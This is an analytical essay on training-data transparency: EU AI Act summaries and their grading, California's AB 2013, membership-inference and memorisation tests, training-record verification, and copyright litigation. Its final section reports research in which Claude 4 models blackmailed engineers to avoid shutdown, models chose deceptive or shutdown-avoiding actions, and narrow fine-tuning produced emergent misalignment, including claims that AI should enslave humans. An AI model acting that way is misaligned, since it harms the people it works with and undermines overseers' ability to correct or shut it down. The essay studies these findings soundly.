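In January, Blankvoort and colleagues searched the web, the developers' legal pages, their technical reports and the places where they publish models. They found no summary from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Google and OpenAI told the news outlet Euractiv that they were working to understand the requirements, and Mistral did not respond. In March, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reported that the leading developers had still not published any summaries, and pointed out that small teams of researchers had managed to fill in the form.

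Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* offered the plausible explanation that the companies were buying time until the AI Office could penalise them, each waiting for another to publish the first fully compliant summary. The dates on the documents fit this explanation. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro models, is dated 2 July. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July, three days before the AI Office gained its powers.

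All six companies have now published summaries. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running list, included 80 summaries by 2 December 2026, and the lab had graded 64 of them. The lab also named 46 models that it believed needed a summary but for which it had found none.

| Company | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness | Models with no summary found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
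| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ | 4 |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C | 14 |
| Anthropic | 8 | C or C+ | D+ | 6 |
| Meta | 3 | C | D+ | 0 |
| Mistral | 5 | C | C | 2 |
| xAI | 2 | C or C+ | C | 0 |

A C means a score between 50% and 60%, and a D+ between 40% and 50%. Thirteen of the 64 summaries earned at least a B+ for transparency (80% or higher), and they came mostly from small companies, open-source groups and publicly funded projects. Some of these developers had less to describe. Maynard, a blogger who collects the summaries, notes that Google, Meta and OpenAI report image, audio and video data, while the open developers in his collection trained only on text. But a large company can do better, as Nvidia did with a B for its Nemotron 3 and 3.5 models.

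The last column of the table is the least certain. The lab calls its list of missing summaries preliminary, and a company may be relying on one document for several models. Google's summary covers the whole Gemini 3 Pro "family", and OpenAI writes that its account of the types and quantities of data in GPT-5.5 also applies to the model's later releases. Anthropic and Mistral publish separate summaries for related models, which the lab considers more informative because the summaries often show real differences. The list also leaves out some developers, including Alibaba and Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models.

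Summaries are also hard to find. OpenAI links to its summary from a general help page on the AI Act instead of from the model's documentation, and the lab found some companies' pages only by accident. There is no official register. Blankvoort and colleagues suggest that the AI Office host all the summaries on one site, which would cost little and save every journalist and author from repeating the same search.

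IBM and Writer had the two highest scores on the Stanford index, but both are on the list of companies with missing summaries, IBM for four models and Writer for two. IBM had disclosed more about its data than any other company in that index, so it is unlikely to be hiding what the template asks for. It may have published a summary where the lab did not look, or it may not have filled in the template yet. Either way, a developer's general openness is a poor guide to whether it has met this duty.

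For buyers, a developer's signature on the EU's Code of Practice also seems to be a poor guide to the quality of its documentation. The code is a voluntary set of commitments on transparency, copyright and safety that developers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI signed it but had published no summary by March 2026. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not the one on transparency, but its summary for Grok 4.5 earned a C for usefulness, slightly better than the D+ that OpenAI and Anthropic earned. Two or three companies are too few to prove anything about the code.

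### What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-5.5

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is seven pages long and fairly typical of the large companies' summaries. OpenAI put the model on the EU market on 23 April 2026. The version the lab graded dates from 26 June, about nine weeks after the legal deadline, and OpenAI updated it on 29 July. The later version is still labelled "v1", does not explain what changed, and has the same main gaps.

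OpenAI ticks the highest size band for text, images, audio and video, which means it trained on more than 10 trillion tokens and more than a million hours of video. It reports using conversations from ChatGPT and Codex, its coding assistant, subject to users' settings. It also used the US government's list of notorious piracy sites as a signal when deciding which websites to exclude. OpenAI disclosed no such details when it released GPT-4.

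The section on public datasets is weaker. OpenAI says that it used public text, images, video and audio, but the only dataset it names is Common Crawl, for text. It does not give the version, so a website owner cannot tell which of the archive's indexes to search. Given the template's 3% threshold for naming a dataset, leaving out all image datasets would be proper only if OpenAI had used at least 34 public ones, none of them above the threshold. The same applies to audio and video. That is possible, but an incomplete answer seems more likely.

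The template's question on licensed data is whether the company has commercial agreements with rightsholders. OpenAI ticks "Other" instead of yes or no, and explains that it has broad partnerships that "may include" access to archives. It describes its other private datasets as covering "a diverse set of domains and contexts". That description would fit almost any collection, so a reader cannot tell whether the datasets contain medical records, novels or office documents.

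OpenAI names one crawler, GPTBot, and says that it collected data from about 2018 to December 2025. But OpenAI announced GPTBot only in August 2023, so it presumably used something else in the earlier years that it has not named. A website owner who searches her server records from those years for GPTBot would find nothing, whether or not OpenAI had copied her pages. The template also calls for the most heavily scraped domains, but OpenAI lists kinds of site instead, such as patent repositories and "region-specific portals". The owner of the lighthouse website would therefore not even learn which larger sites were scraped most.

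OpenAI's answers on user data could mislead someone who reads quickly. It ticks no when asked whether it trained on users' interactions with the model, but yes when asked about its other services, and names ChatGPT and Codex. The first answer may be accurate if OpenAI takes the question to mean conversations with GPT-5.5 itself, which nobody could have had before the model existed. But most people who want to know whether OpenAI trained on their chats would take that answer to mean it didn't.

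Other companies left similar gaps. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), a review from 7 August, reported that no developer had specified which websites it crawled. Anthropic's summary does not help anyone find out whether it scraped Reddit users' comments, as Reddit alleged in a 2025 lawsuit. Mistral did not name its crawlers, so website owners cannot block them by name. xAI described no measures for removing child sexual abuse material. The lab also objected to phrases such as Anthropic's "some data was collected up to" a certain date, because they leave unclear when the rest was collected.

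Anyone can check these faults by opening the documents, so they are better evidence than the letter grades. The lab also makes mistakes. Its page on GPT-5.5 gives the model's publication date as 7 August 2025, more than eight months before the date in OpenAI's summary.

### California's shorter statements

Developers had to publish their Californian statements by 1 January 2026, seven months before the EU could impose penalties. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, describes early compliance as broad and vague. He reports that OpenAI's statement lists publicly available internet sources, datasets licensed from third parties, synthetic data, and human-labelled and user data.

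That list covers, at least in general terms, three of AB 2013's twelve items: the sources of the data, whether the company licensed any, and whether it used synthetic data. According to Orr, the statement leaves unclear whether the data includes private information. If he is right, OpenAI has missed one of the easiest items, since the law explicitly requires developers to state whether the datasets include personal information. Orr also complains that copyright holders can't tell from the statement whether OpenAI used their work, and that readers can't use it to compare the data's effects on different groups of people. Both requests are reasonable, but AB 2013 does not require either disclosure.

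OpenAI's European summary would fill some of the gaps for a Californian who wants to know what went into GPT-5.5. It gives size ranges, types of data, the years of crawling, and some of the filtering, all of which California also asks about. It does not say when OpenAI first used the datasets, or whether they include aggregate consumer information. On personal information, it says only that OpenAI filters its data to "reduce" the amount, which implies that some is left.

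Anthropic sorts its data in much the same way. In a general notice about training, separate from its legal summaries, it lists web pages, purchased or openly available datasets, and conversations that users submitted as feedback or agreed to share. It also says the third-party material may include "physical texts". That is a little more specific than "licensed data" and might prompt an author to ask whether her book was used.

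### Enforcement

The AI Office spent the first year of the EU rules supporting developers and holding technical discussions about compliance, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The firm thinks it is hard to predict how the office will use the enforcement powers it gained in August. The AI Accountability Lab, citing Euractiv, notes in its list that the office is investigating compliance with the summary duty.

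The office can establish some failures without inspecting training data, such as when a developer has published no summary for a new model, or has said that it used a crawler without naming it. The missing domain lists are nearly as clear. The template's instructions specify the top 10% of domains, though OpenAI might argue that describing the kinds of site is enough, because the field's title refers to a "summary" of the most relevant domain names. No company appears to have listed its domains by August, so the office could settle the matter for all of them with one decision.

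Vague answers are harder to penalise. An official could reject "a diverse set of domains and contexts" as a description of private data, but would then have to explain how much detail is enough, which the template does not specify. A false answer may look good and would get full marks under the graders' scheme.

California would have more trouble because AB 2013 has no form, so the state can't point to a field left blank. The attorney general would probably have to persuade a court that a statement was too vague to count as the "high-level summary" the law requires. He also has a tactical reason for caution. OpenAI and Anthropic had posted their summaries easily, and that counted against xAI in court. Attacking those summaries as too general would support xAI's argument that the law demands much more than its rivals have disclosed. A case about one plain omission, such as a company's failure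 to say whether its data includes personal information, would avoid most of that problem.

### Recording why, as well as what

Orr's main criticism would apply even to a summary that listed every domain. He argues that knowing what a dataset contains does little to explain why the developer included it, and that people need the reasons to contest the decision. For example, outsiders do not know how the large companies' crawlers choose which pages to visit first. Research on web crawlers suggests that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites that belong to institutions. Orr adds that developers build datasets by trial and error and then describe the process as a tidy series of steps, which hides the points where they could have chosen differently.

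A developer's reasons for choosing its training data matter more to some readers than to others. An author deciding whether to sue needs to know whether the developer copied her book more than why it chose the book. Someone who speaks a minority language and finds that a model writes it badly has more use for the reasons, but she still needs to know which websites the developer used before she can challenge the choice.

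The current rules require developers to explain very little about their reasons. The EU template has no field for them, and under the Dublin grading scheme a developer loses marks for explaining why it included a type of content instead of just describing it. OpenAI lost marks on its GPT-5.5 summary partly for this. The graders were following the template, but this gives companies a small incentive to explain less. California does require developers to state how the datasets further the system's purpose and why they cleaned them, but a company can satisfy both requirements with an uninformative phrase like "to improve quality".

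A useful record of reasons would need to be more specific. For Apertus's quality filter, it could include how the team chose the examples of good writing used to train the grader, why it kept the top tenth of documents rather than the top fifth, how each option performed in its tests, and what sort of writing the filter removed. If the discarded pages included most of the informal or regional writing in some language, its speakers would have something definite to object to.

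Recording the reasons for a decision would take little time if the team did it while making the decision. Reconstructing them a year later would take longer and would probably produce the tidy story that Orr complains about, so the entries would need dates. A law could limit the work by covering only choices that add, remove or reweight a large share of the data.

The larger drawback is commercial, because a record of which filters a developer tried and how well each one worked would save rivals from running the same experiments. A list of websites shows only what the developer used. Developers therefore have a much better claim to secrecy for their test results than for the names of the sites they scraped. They could give the results to a regulator and publish only the decision and a short explanation.

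Confidential filing would not remove the legal risk, because a court could still order a developer to produce the record in a lawsuit. A note saying that the team kept pirated novels because the model wrote better with them would greatly help the novelists' lawyers. Staff who knew this would be tempted to write something blander, or to settle the matter in conversation and record only the outcome. Many honest entries would be short anyway, since developers often choose a filter just because it raised the model's test scores. A reader could still learn from such an entry which tests the developer cared about, and whether anyone had checked the filter's effect on the languages or people she was concerned with.

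## Testing claims about training data

The Dublin grades do not show whether a summary is true. Someone who doubts a summary can test the finished model, search the data if the developer has released it, check the developer's training records, or sue.

| Check | Access it needs | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | The probability the model gives to each token of a text, and ideally a similar model that never saw the text | The model probably trained on the text |
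| Memorisation test | The text and the model's output, or its probabilities for an exact measurement | The words were somewhere in the training data |
| Corpus search | The training data | The text is in the data the developer released |
| Proof of training data | The developer's data, settings and saved copies of the model | The recorded data could have produced the model |
| Court-ordered disclosure | A lawsuit | What the developer downloaded, bought, kept or deleted |

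Some claims are too vague to check with any of these methods. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) observed that developers tend to describe their data in general terms that nobody can verify.

### Membership inference and its errors

Training raises the probability a model assigns to the text it learned from, and membership inference is a statistical test for that increase. A novelist can learn little from the probability alone about whether a developer used her book, because it also depends on how predictable the writing is. A model can assign a high probability to a plain recipe it has never seen, and may still assign a low one to a strange novel after training on it.

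Stronger tests compare two explanations. Let *s* be the model's loss on the text, which is lower when the model predicts the text better. The likelihood ratio is

Λ = *P*(*s* | the model trained on the text) / *P*(*s* | the model did not train on it).

To test whether a model trained on a particular text, a tester can train many reference models, some with the text and some without, and compare the tested model's loss on the text, *s*, with the losses in each group. The comparison gives an estimate of the likelihood ratio Λ. If Λ is 4, the observed loss is four times as likely from a model that trained on the text as from one that did not. A tester with only one reference model, trained without the text, can use a simpler score, the difference between the log-probabilities that the tested model and the reference model give to the text.

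The tester then chooses a threshold and flags every text that scores above it. The true-positive rate is the share of used texts that the test flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of unused texts that it flags. Researchers often summarise a test by its AUC, the chance that a random used text scores higher than a random unused one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

Suppose an authors' society tests 1,000 works, 100 of which a developer used for training, and the test detects 5% of the used works, finding five and missing 95. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it also flags about 0.9 of the 900 unused works, so about 85% of the flagged works were used (5 out of 5.9). At a rate of 1%, it flags nine unused works, and only about 36% of the flagged works were used (5 out of 14).

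The result also depends on how many works the developer used, which the society does not know. If the developer had used only ten of the 1,000 works, about 34% of the accusations would be correct at the stricter rate and about 5% at the looser one. A court therefore cannot judge how likely an accusation is to be right from a low false-positive rate alone.

### Why early tests failed or misled

In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) ran five membership inference tests on the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters. The models were trained on the Pile, a public collection with a separate portion kept out of training, so the researchers knew which texts had been used in training. No test reached an AUC of 0.6 on any kind of text except computer code.

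Researchers suggest two reasons why it is hard to tell whether a language model was trained on a particular document. First, the model is trained on an enormous amount of text roughly once, so each document has little effect on it. Second, documents that weren't used in training share a lot of wording with those that were. In unused Wikipedia articles, about a third of seven-word sequences also appeared somewhere in the training data.

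Other researchers had reported AUCs above 0.7, and Duan and colleagues showed how such results can arise. They kept the Wikipedia articles used in training, which dated from before March 2020, but replaced the ones not used in training with articles created from August 2023 onwards. On the largest model, the AUC of the best test rose from 0.58 to 0.80. The newer articles contained names and events to which an older model assigned low probability, so the test was largely separating old articles from new ones. A newspaper that compared its archive with this year's articles could get a similarly high and misleading score.

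### What stronger tests achieve

The weak results may have been caused by weak tests, since few researchers can afford to train many reference models. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters. They applied the likelihood-ratio test with 128 reference models at a time. For models trained for one pass over the amount of data usually recommended for their size, the AUC never reached 0.7, and for the largest model it was 0.55.

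One model had trained on 713 of the 1,000 texts that the test flagged most confidently as its training data, whereas random choice would have given about 500. More than a quarter of the test's most confident flags were therefore wrong. An outsider cannot train 128 copies of a commercial model, so they should expect less accurate results.

Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, tried 18 tests for whether a text was used to train Olmo 2, an earlier fully open model from the Allen Institute, in sizes up to 32 billion parameters. They matched used and unused texts for vocabulary and, where they could, for quality and date. To confirm the match, they trained a classifier on the words alone, and it did no better than chance at telling the two groups apart. The best tests of the model averaged an AUC of 0.68. Curated mathematics problems were much easier to detect than other material.

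*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative experiment so far. The researchers repeated a 50-billion-token stage in the training of the smallest Olmo 2 model, using the same data in the same order except for 7,814 documents that they swapped in. They chose each of these at random from a pair of documents similar in type, length and difficulty, and left out the other. As the reference, they used the Allen Institute's original model, which was not trained on either document in any pair.

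Training the model once on a document that was new to it made each of the document's tokens about 2% more probable on average. In 85% of pairs, the included document gained more than its partner. This is clear evidence of an effect, but the effect is rarely enough to identify a particular document. The simple one-reference test identified 3.8% of the used documents at a false-positive rate of 1%, and 0.19% at a rate of 0.1%. A refined version that accounts for the noise in each document's score did better. The table applies these rates to the 1,000 works of the authors' society.

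| Test by Banaei and colleagues | False-positive rate | Used works found (of 100) | Unused works flagged (of 900) | Accusations that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1% | 3.8 | 9 | 30% |
| Simple | 0.1% | 0.19 | 0.9 | 17% |
| Refined | 1% | 8.8 | 9 | 49% |
| Refined | 0.1% | 2.9 | 0.9 | 77% |

With the simple test, the stricter threshold makes accusations less reliable because it removes a larger share of the correct ones than of the false ones. The 5% in the earlier example was therefore too high for a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Even at its best, the refined test would find three works in 100, and about a quarter of its accusations would be wrong.

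These figures also depend on a nearly ideal reference model. A model trained separately on the same data in a different order worked almost as well, but few outsiders could train such a model because they would need the developer's data and methods. Tests without a reference model performed close to chance. Shi and colleagues did not match their texts for difficulty, so their score of 0.68 may partly reflect how predictable the texts were.

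A claimant can more easily show that a model was trained on a text if the text was repeated in the training data. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the simple test caught 6% of scientific papers that appeared once in the training data, 41% of those that appeared four times and 79% of those that appeared eight times. These rates are rough because each group of repeated papers had only about 100 pairs. A bestseller that many websites have copied is therefore probably easier to detect than an obscure novel.

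### Testing many works together

Publishers have a better chance than individual authors of detecting that a model trained on their work, because they usually have more documents to test. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) argued in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that membership inference works on language models only when the tester combines evidence from several documents. In the Olmo 2 experiment, 13 matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection, at the usual 5% significance level. When the tester used a weaker reference, the public version of the model from before that training stage, 87 pairs were needed.

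Testing one long book is a poor substitute for testing many documents. For scientific papers, scoring the text beyond the first 4,096 tokens barely improved the simple test's accuracy.

The publisher also needs comparable texts that the model was not trained on. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 unused scientific papers with unused posts from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, the test wrongly classified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. Testing more documents does not fix this error. A newspaper would need unpublished articles that match its published ones in subject, style and date, and it probably has few. It could prepare for future models by writing two versions of some passages, publishing one chosen by coin toss, and keeping the other private.

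The test can fail if a text's wording differs from the version used in training. Duan and colleagues took texts from the training data and replaced one token in each at random. When their reference-based test was set to flag 10% of texts that were not in the training data, it flagged fewer than 1% of the altered texts. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) concludes that such tests are weak evidence in court, because an accused developer could have paraphrased its data before training. A developer that trains on machine-rewritten articles might also escape detection unintentionally.

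### What a model can reproduce

Models can sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, which researchers call memorisation. A model almost never produces a long, distinctive passage word for word by chance, so a successful memorisation test is much stronger evidence about a single work than a membership score.

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books. The researchers gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. This is the product of 50 probabilities, so it is usually tiny. Even a model that assigned a 90% probability to each correct token would reproduce the passage only 0.5% of the time (0.9<sup>50</sup>). The researchers counted a passage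 as memorised if the probability was at least 0.1%, and they repeated the test every ten characters through the whole book.

In Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, memorised passages covered about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Passages that the model would reproduce at least half the time covered 43%. Given only the first few words, the model generated a nearly exact copy of the entire book. Books3, a collection Meta used to train the model, also included *Sandman Slim* by Richard Kadrey, who sued Meta, but less than 0.4% of that novel was extractable. Coverage was below 2% for most of the 200 books tested. The researchers chose half of the books deliberately, so the results do not come from a fair sample of Books3.

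The researchers also tested four books published after the Llama models were trained. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came near the threshold. They then tested Microsoft's Phi-4, which had not trained on whole copyrighted books. It could reproduce four small parts of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, all widely copied quotations, including Bible verses and part of a speech by Barack Obama. A match therefore shows that the words were in the training data but not which copy the model learned from, and the source is much less certain for a famous paragraph than for many chapters of a novel.

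A model's failure to reproduce a text does not show that the text was absent from the training data. Kadrey's novel is the clearest example, because it was in the data but the test could recover almost none of it. The result also depends on how much of the book the tester supplies. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* when given 50-token openings and nearly 80% when given 800-token openings.

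Chatbots are also harder to test because developers train them to refuse such requests. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, found that a commercial model that refused to continue a book still held nearly all of it. A refusal is therefore not evidence of what the training data contains.

Memorisation tests also miss texts that membership inference detects. Hayes and colleagues tried to extract the 713 texts that their membership inference test had correctly identified. The easiest one to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. A novelist who cannot extract her book from a model may still find statistical evidence that the model was trained on it, but only if she can see the model's probabilities. Ahmed and colleagues could not see these probabilities for the four commercial models they tested, so membership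 inference is mainly practical on open-weight models.

### Searching open data

If a developer has released its training data, the novelist can search it for her book. Researchers have built indexes that count how often any phrase occurs in trillions of words. Shi and colleagues used one to make sure that their unused texts shared little wording with Olmo 2's data. Banaei and colleagues used dates and sources to pick documents that were probably new to the same model, but had to remove 156 of them after searching its training data for shared passages of at least 40 words.

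OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute, takes an answer from an Olmo model and searches the model's training data for long word-for-word matches. It highlights the matches and shows the documents that contain them. If the model gives a wrong date for a battle, a user may find a web page with the same mistake.

A page in the training data may contain the same false claim as a model's answer without having caused the mistake. The claim may also appear in hundreds of other documents, or the model may have produced it from general patterns. To establish cause, researchers would have to retrain the model without the page or any other copies of the claim and see whether the answer changed.

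The Olmo 2 experiment shows how misleading a match could be. Training on the inserted papers raised the log probability of other scientific papers, which the model had never seen, by 0.042 per token. Including a paper in the data raised that paper's log probability by only a further 0.023 per token. The model therefore got better at predicting each inserted paper mostly by learning from similar ones, and a search for identical wording would miss that influence.

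### Checking the training record against the model

A developer could release one dataset and train on another. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced "Proof-of-Training-Data", which is any procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier, such as a regulator, that certain data produced a certain set of parameters.

Training is a calculation, so a verifier can repeat parts of it. A basic procedure has three steps:

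1. Before training, the developer commits to the random numbers that will be used during training, so that it cannot choose convenient ones afterwards.
2. During training, it saves checkpoints and records which data the model saw between them.
3. The verifier loads a checkpoint, repeats the training with the recorded data, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. If the two differ too much, the verifier rejects the record.

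Repeating every interval would take as much computation as training the model again, so a verifier would probably check a sample. If a share *f* of the intervals is false and the verifier repeats *k* of them at random, its chance of catching at least one false interval is 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*k*</sup>, assuming that repeating a false interval always exposes it. With 1% of intervals false, 100 checks would catch at least one 63% of the time. With 0.1% false, they would do so about 10% of the time, so a developer that hid a small pirated collection in a few intervals would probably avoid detection.

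Choi and colleagues also used a test that requires less computation. A model temporarily fits its most recent training data too closely, so a verifier can examine a checkpoint to see whether the model was just trained on a particular text. Their procedures caught a wide variety of attempted deceptions, including every known attack on an earlier kind of proof, but a new attack might still evade them.

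All this assumes the developer kept complete records and will show them, along with the model's parameters, to the verifier. The records must also go back to the untrained model. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposed a public trust to manage training data, warned that a developer could train on its own scraped data first and on the approved data afterwards. It also expected that developers would be reluctant to hand over such records because of commercial concerns. Different chips can give slightly different results, so the verifier must tolerate small discrepancies, and a dishonest developer may try to hide changes among them.

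The Olmo 2 experiment offers some evidence of progress since 2023, although Banaei and colleagues designed it for another purpose. They used public records to reconstruct the order of 12 million pieces of training data and repeated an entire stage of training. They also confirmed that a document's trace is strongest soon after the model trains on it. For documents inserted early, about a fifth of the trace remained at the end of the stage. But they could not afford to repeat the previous stage, which used 4 trillion tokens, even for a model with only 1 billion parameters. The same work on a leading commercial model would cost a regulator much more.

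A verified record would be particularly useful to an honest developer because it could support the claim that a work was not used, which tests of the finished model cannot do. Neither the EU template nor California's AB 2013 requires such a record.

### What lawsuits have brought out

None of these technical checks would reveal whether a developer bought or pirated a book, which was the deciding question in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. As Kochetkov explains, the court held that training on lawfully obtained books was fair use, but that acquiring pirated copies and keeping them in a central library was not.

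Judge William Alsup's ruling of June 2025 said that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated books and later bought millions of printed ones, cut off their bindings and scanned them. Anthropic's public notice about training mentions "physical texts", which only hints at the scanning, and does not suggest the piracy. The settlement then gave authors a searchable list of nearly half a million works. No developer had volunteered anything comparable about copyrighted books, though the list shows only which works Anthropic downloaded, not which it trained on.

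Lawsuits against OpenAI have revealed some information about Books1 and Books2, two collections whose contents the GPT-3 paper did not specify. Court documents unsealed in 2024 in the Authors Guild's case show that OpenAI had stopped using both collections and deleted them in 2022. The plaintiffs' lawyers estimated that the collections had contained more than 100,000 published books. This estimate comes from one side of the dispute and is harder to check because the collections were deleted.

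Courts can order a developer to hand over emails and purchase records and can make its staff answer questions under oath, so a lawsuit can reveal what data the developer used and why. But much of what a claimant learns stays confidential, and a settlement usually ends the inquiry.

Litigation does not always produce evidence about the model. Ahmed and colleagues point out that the judges in both *Bartz* and *Kadrey v. Meta* noted the lack of compelling evidence that the models could reproduce the claimants' books. A German court, by contrast, ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by the music-rights society GEMA, finding that memorised text can be an infringing copy both inside a model and in its output. That ruling was under appeal in January 2026.

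Legislators could make lawsuits and technical checks more useful by requiring developers to keep their training data, or at least a detailed inventory with a digital fingerprint of each item, for several years after a model's release. Developers could keep this material confidential until a regulator or court asked for it. Without such a rule, a company may delete a dataset before outsiders know enough to ask about it.

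## What training data tells about a model's behaviour

Even if a developer can prove that its training-data summary is accurate, a hospital thinking of buying the model would still want to know how it will answer patients. Researchers have studied how much behaviour depends on data by training models that differ in one known part of their data and comparing what they do. The differences were sometimes large, but the data responsible was often too small a share of the total, or looked too ordinary, for a summary to reveal it.

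### Removing a subject from the data

Training data is most informative about what a model knows. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, and removed documents related to biological weapons from some models' data. Their software flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list of specialist words. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In a milder version, a small model reviewed the flagged documents in the last stage of training and put the harmless ones back.

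The researchers then tested the models on biology questions used as a proxy for weapons knowledge. They had to discard many questions because anyone who always chose the longest answer would have got 46% right. On a harder version of the test, in which the model could not compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on other subjects did not fall noticeably. Further training on 300 million tokens of biology text restored little of the missing knowledge, whereas safeguards added after pretraining failed after less than a tenth as much training.

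The filtered models could still use a biology passage they were given, so a chatbot with web search might find what its training data left out. The models were also small and hadn't been trained as assistants, and answering biology questions is very different from helping to make a weapon.

A reader could not have learned of the filter from a list of datasets, because the filtered and unfiltered models drew on the same public collection of web pages. A summary would have helped only if it described the filtering. A company need not mention such filtering in an EU summary, because biology papers are legal, and it could answer California's question about cleaning by saying it "removed harmful material". O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering pretraining data for harmful content, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much,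 or how they checked that it worked. A reader would learn more from those details than from the data itself, where she would have to notice that some papers were missing. The researchers sensibly withheld the documents they had removed.

Filtering training data seems to control a model's behaviour less well than its knowledge. Other teams removed toxic text from pretraining data and found that the models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model can learn precise scientific facts only from a small set of documents, while rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests doesn't depend on precise knowledge and can emerge without such documents. If they are right, a clear description of a filter is decent evidence that a model lacks some knowledge but poor evidence that it will behave well.

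### Texts about how AI behaves

Pretraining data also contains a lot of writing about AI, including science fiction and research on systems that deceive people. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model learns its behaviour from such writing. They trained four models, again with 6.9 billion parameters each. One learned from ordinary web text and another from web text with most discussion of AI removed. For the third, they added machine-written documents about AI systems that behave badly, and for the fourth, documents about AI systems that behave well. The added documents made up about 1% of the data.

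They then gave each model 4,174 descriptions of a situation and asked it to choose between an aligned action, which respected what the AI's developers and users wanted, and a misaligned one, such as deceiving them or avoiding shutdown. The added documents described situations like those in some of the questions. The researchers used the remaining questions to test whether any effect carried over to other situations.

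| Training data | Misaligned choices, situations like those in the added documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model that chose at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so 45% and 51% are weak evidence of a bad disposition. The documents about badly behaved AI had a small effect, which disappeared on the held-back questions. The effect of the documents about well-behaved AI is much more convincing because it was large and also appeared on those questions. However, the team could train each model only once, and choosing between two written options is easier than behaving well during a long task.

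Post-training reduced the differences between the models but did not remove them. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary web text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. But the model trained on text about badly behaved AI did so less often than the one trained on ordinary text. Someone who could see all the training data would probably have predicted the opposite. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may correct a fault more easily if the model has already been trained on many examples of it.

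Anthropic has reported something similar in its commercial models. In tests with invented scenarios, some Claude 4 models blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute this mainly to safety training that consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, without tasks in which the model uses software tools. They think the model fell back, in unfamiliar situations, on what pretraining had taught it to expect of an AI in a story. Training on documents about Claude's principles and on stories about admirable AI cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This is a company's explanation of its own product, but it fits the results of the independent experiment.

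Neither cause would be visible in a typical summary. Under the EU template, a developer that adds machine-written stories has to name the model that wrote them but not their subject. At 1% of the data, the stories would also be below the 3% threshold for naming a public dataset. A complete list of datasets with a one-line description of each would reveal them. To learn how ordinary web pages portray AI, an outsider would have to search the full data. A reader could have discovered the gap in Claude's safety training only from a description of the post-training tasks, and only by asking why none of them involved tools.

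### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow task can change how it behaves on subjects that the examples never mention. Betley, Warncke and colleagues described this effect in *Nature* in January 2026 and called it emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. According to a press notice in Japanese, Nature Asia's *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある*, the new model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a chosen set of unrelated questions, including the opinion that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. The effect also appeared in a model from Alibaba. Nature Asia notes that nobody yet knows how the bad behaviour spreads from one task to another.

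Researchers at OpenAI repeated and extended the experiment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 wrong answers about a single subject, such as health, law or car maintenance, also made it broadly misaligned. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. A company adapting a chatbot for clinics could therefore misalign it by accident if it trained the chatbot on a poor set of past advice, though most real collections would contain far more correct answers than these did.

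A summary would describe the original dataset as source code. If its 6,000 examples were each 1,000 tokens long, they would make up less than a millionth of the training data of a model in the EU's top size band for text. A list of datasets might describe them as programming exercises, which would not cause concern. With full access to the data, a security specialist could find the flaws in the code and a doctor could find the errors in the health advice, but before this research neither would have had reason to expect that training on such data would lead a model to produce answers in favour of enslaving humanity.

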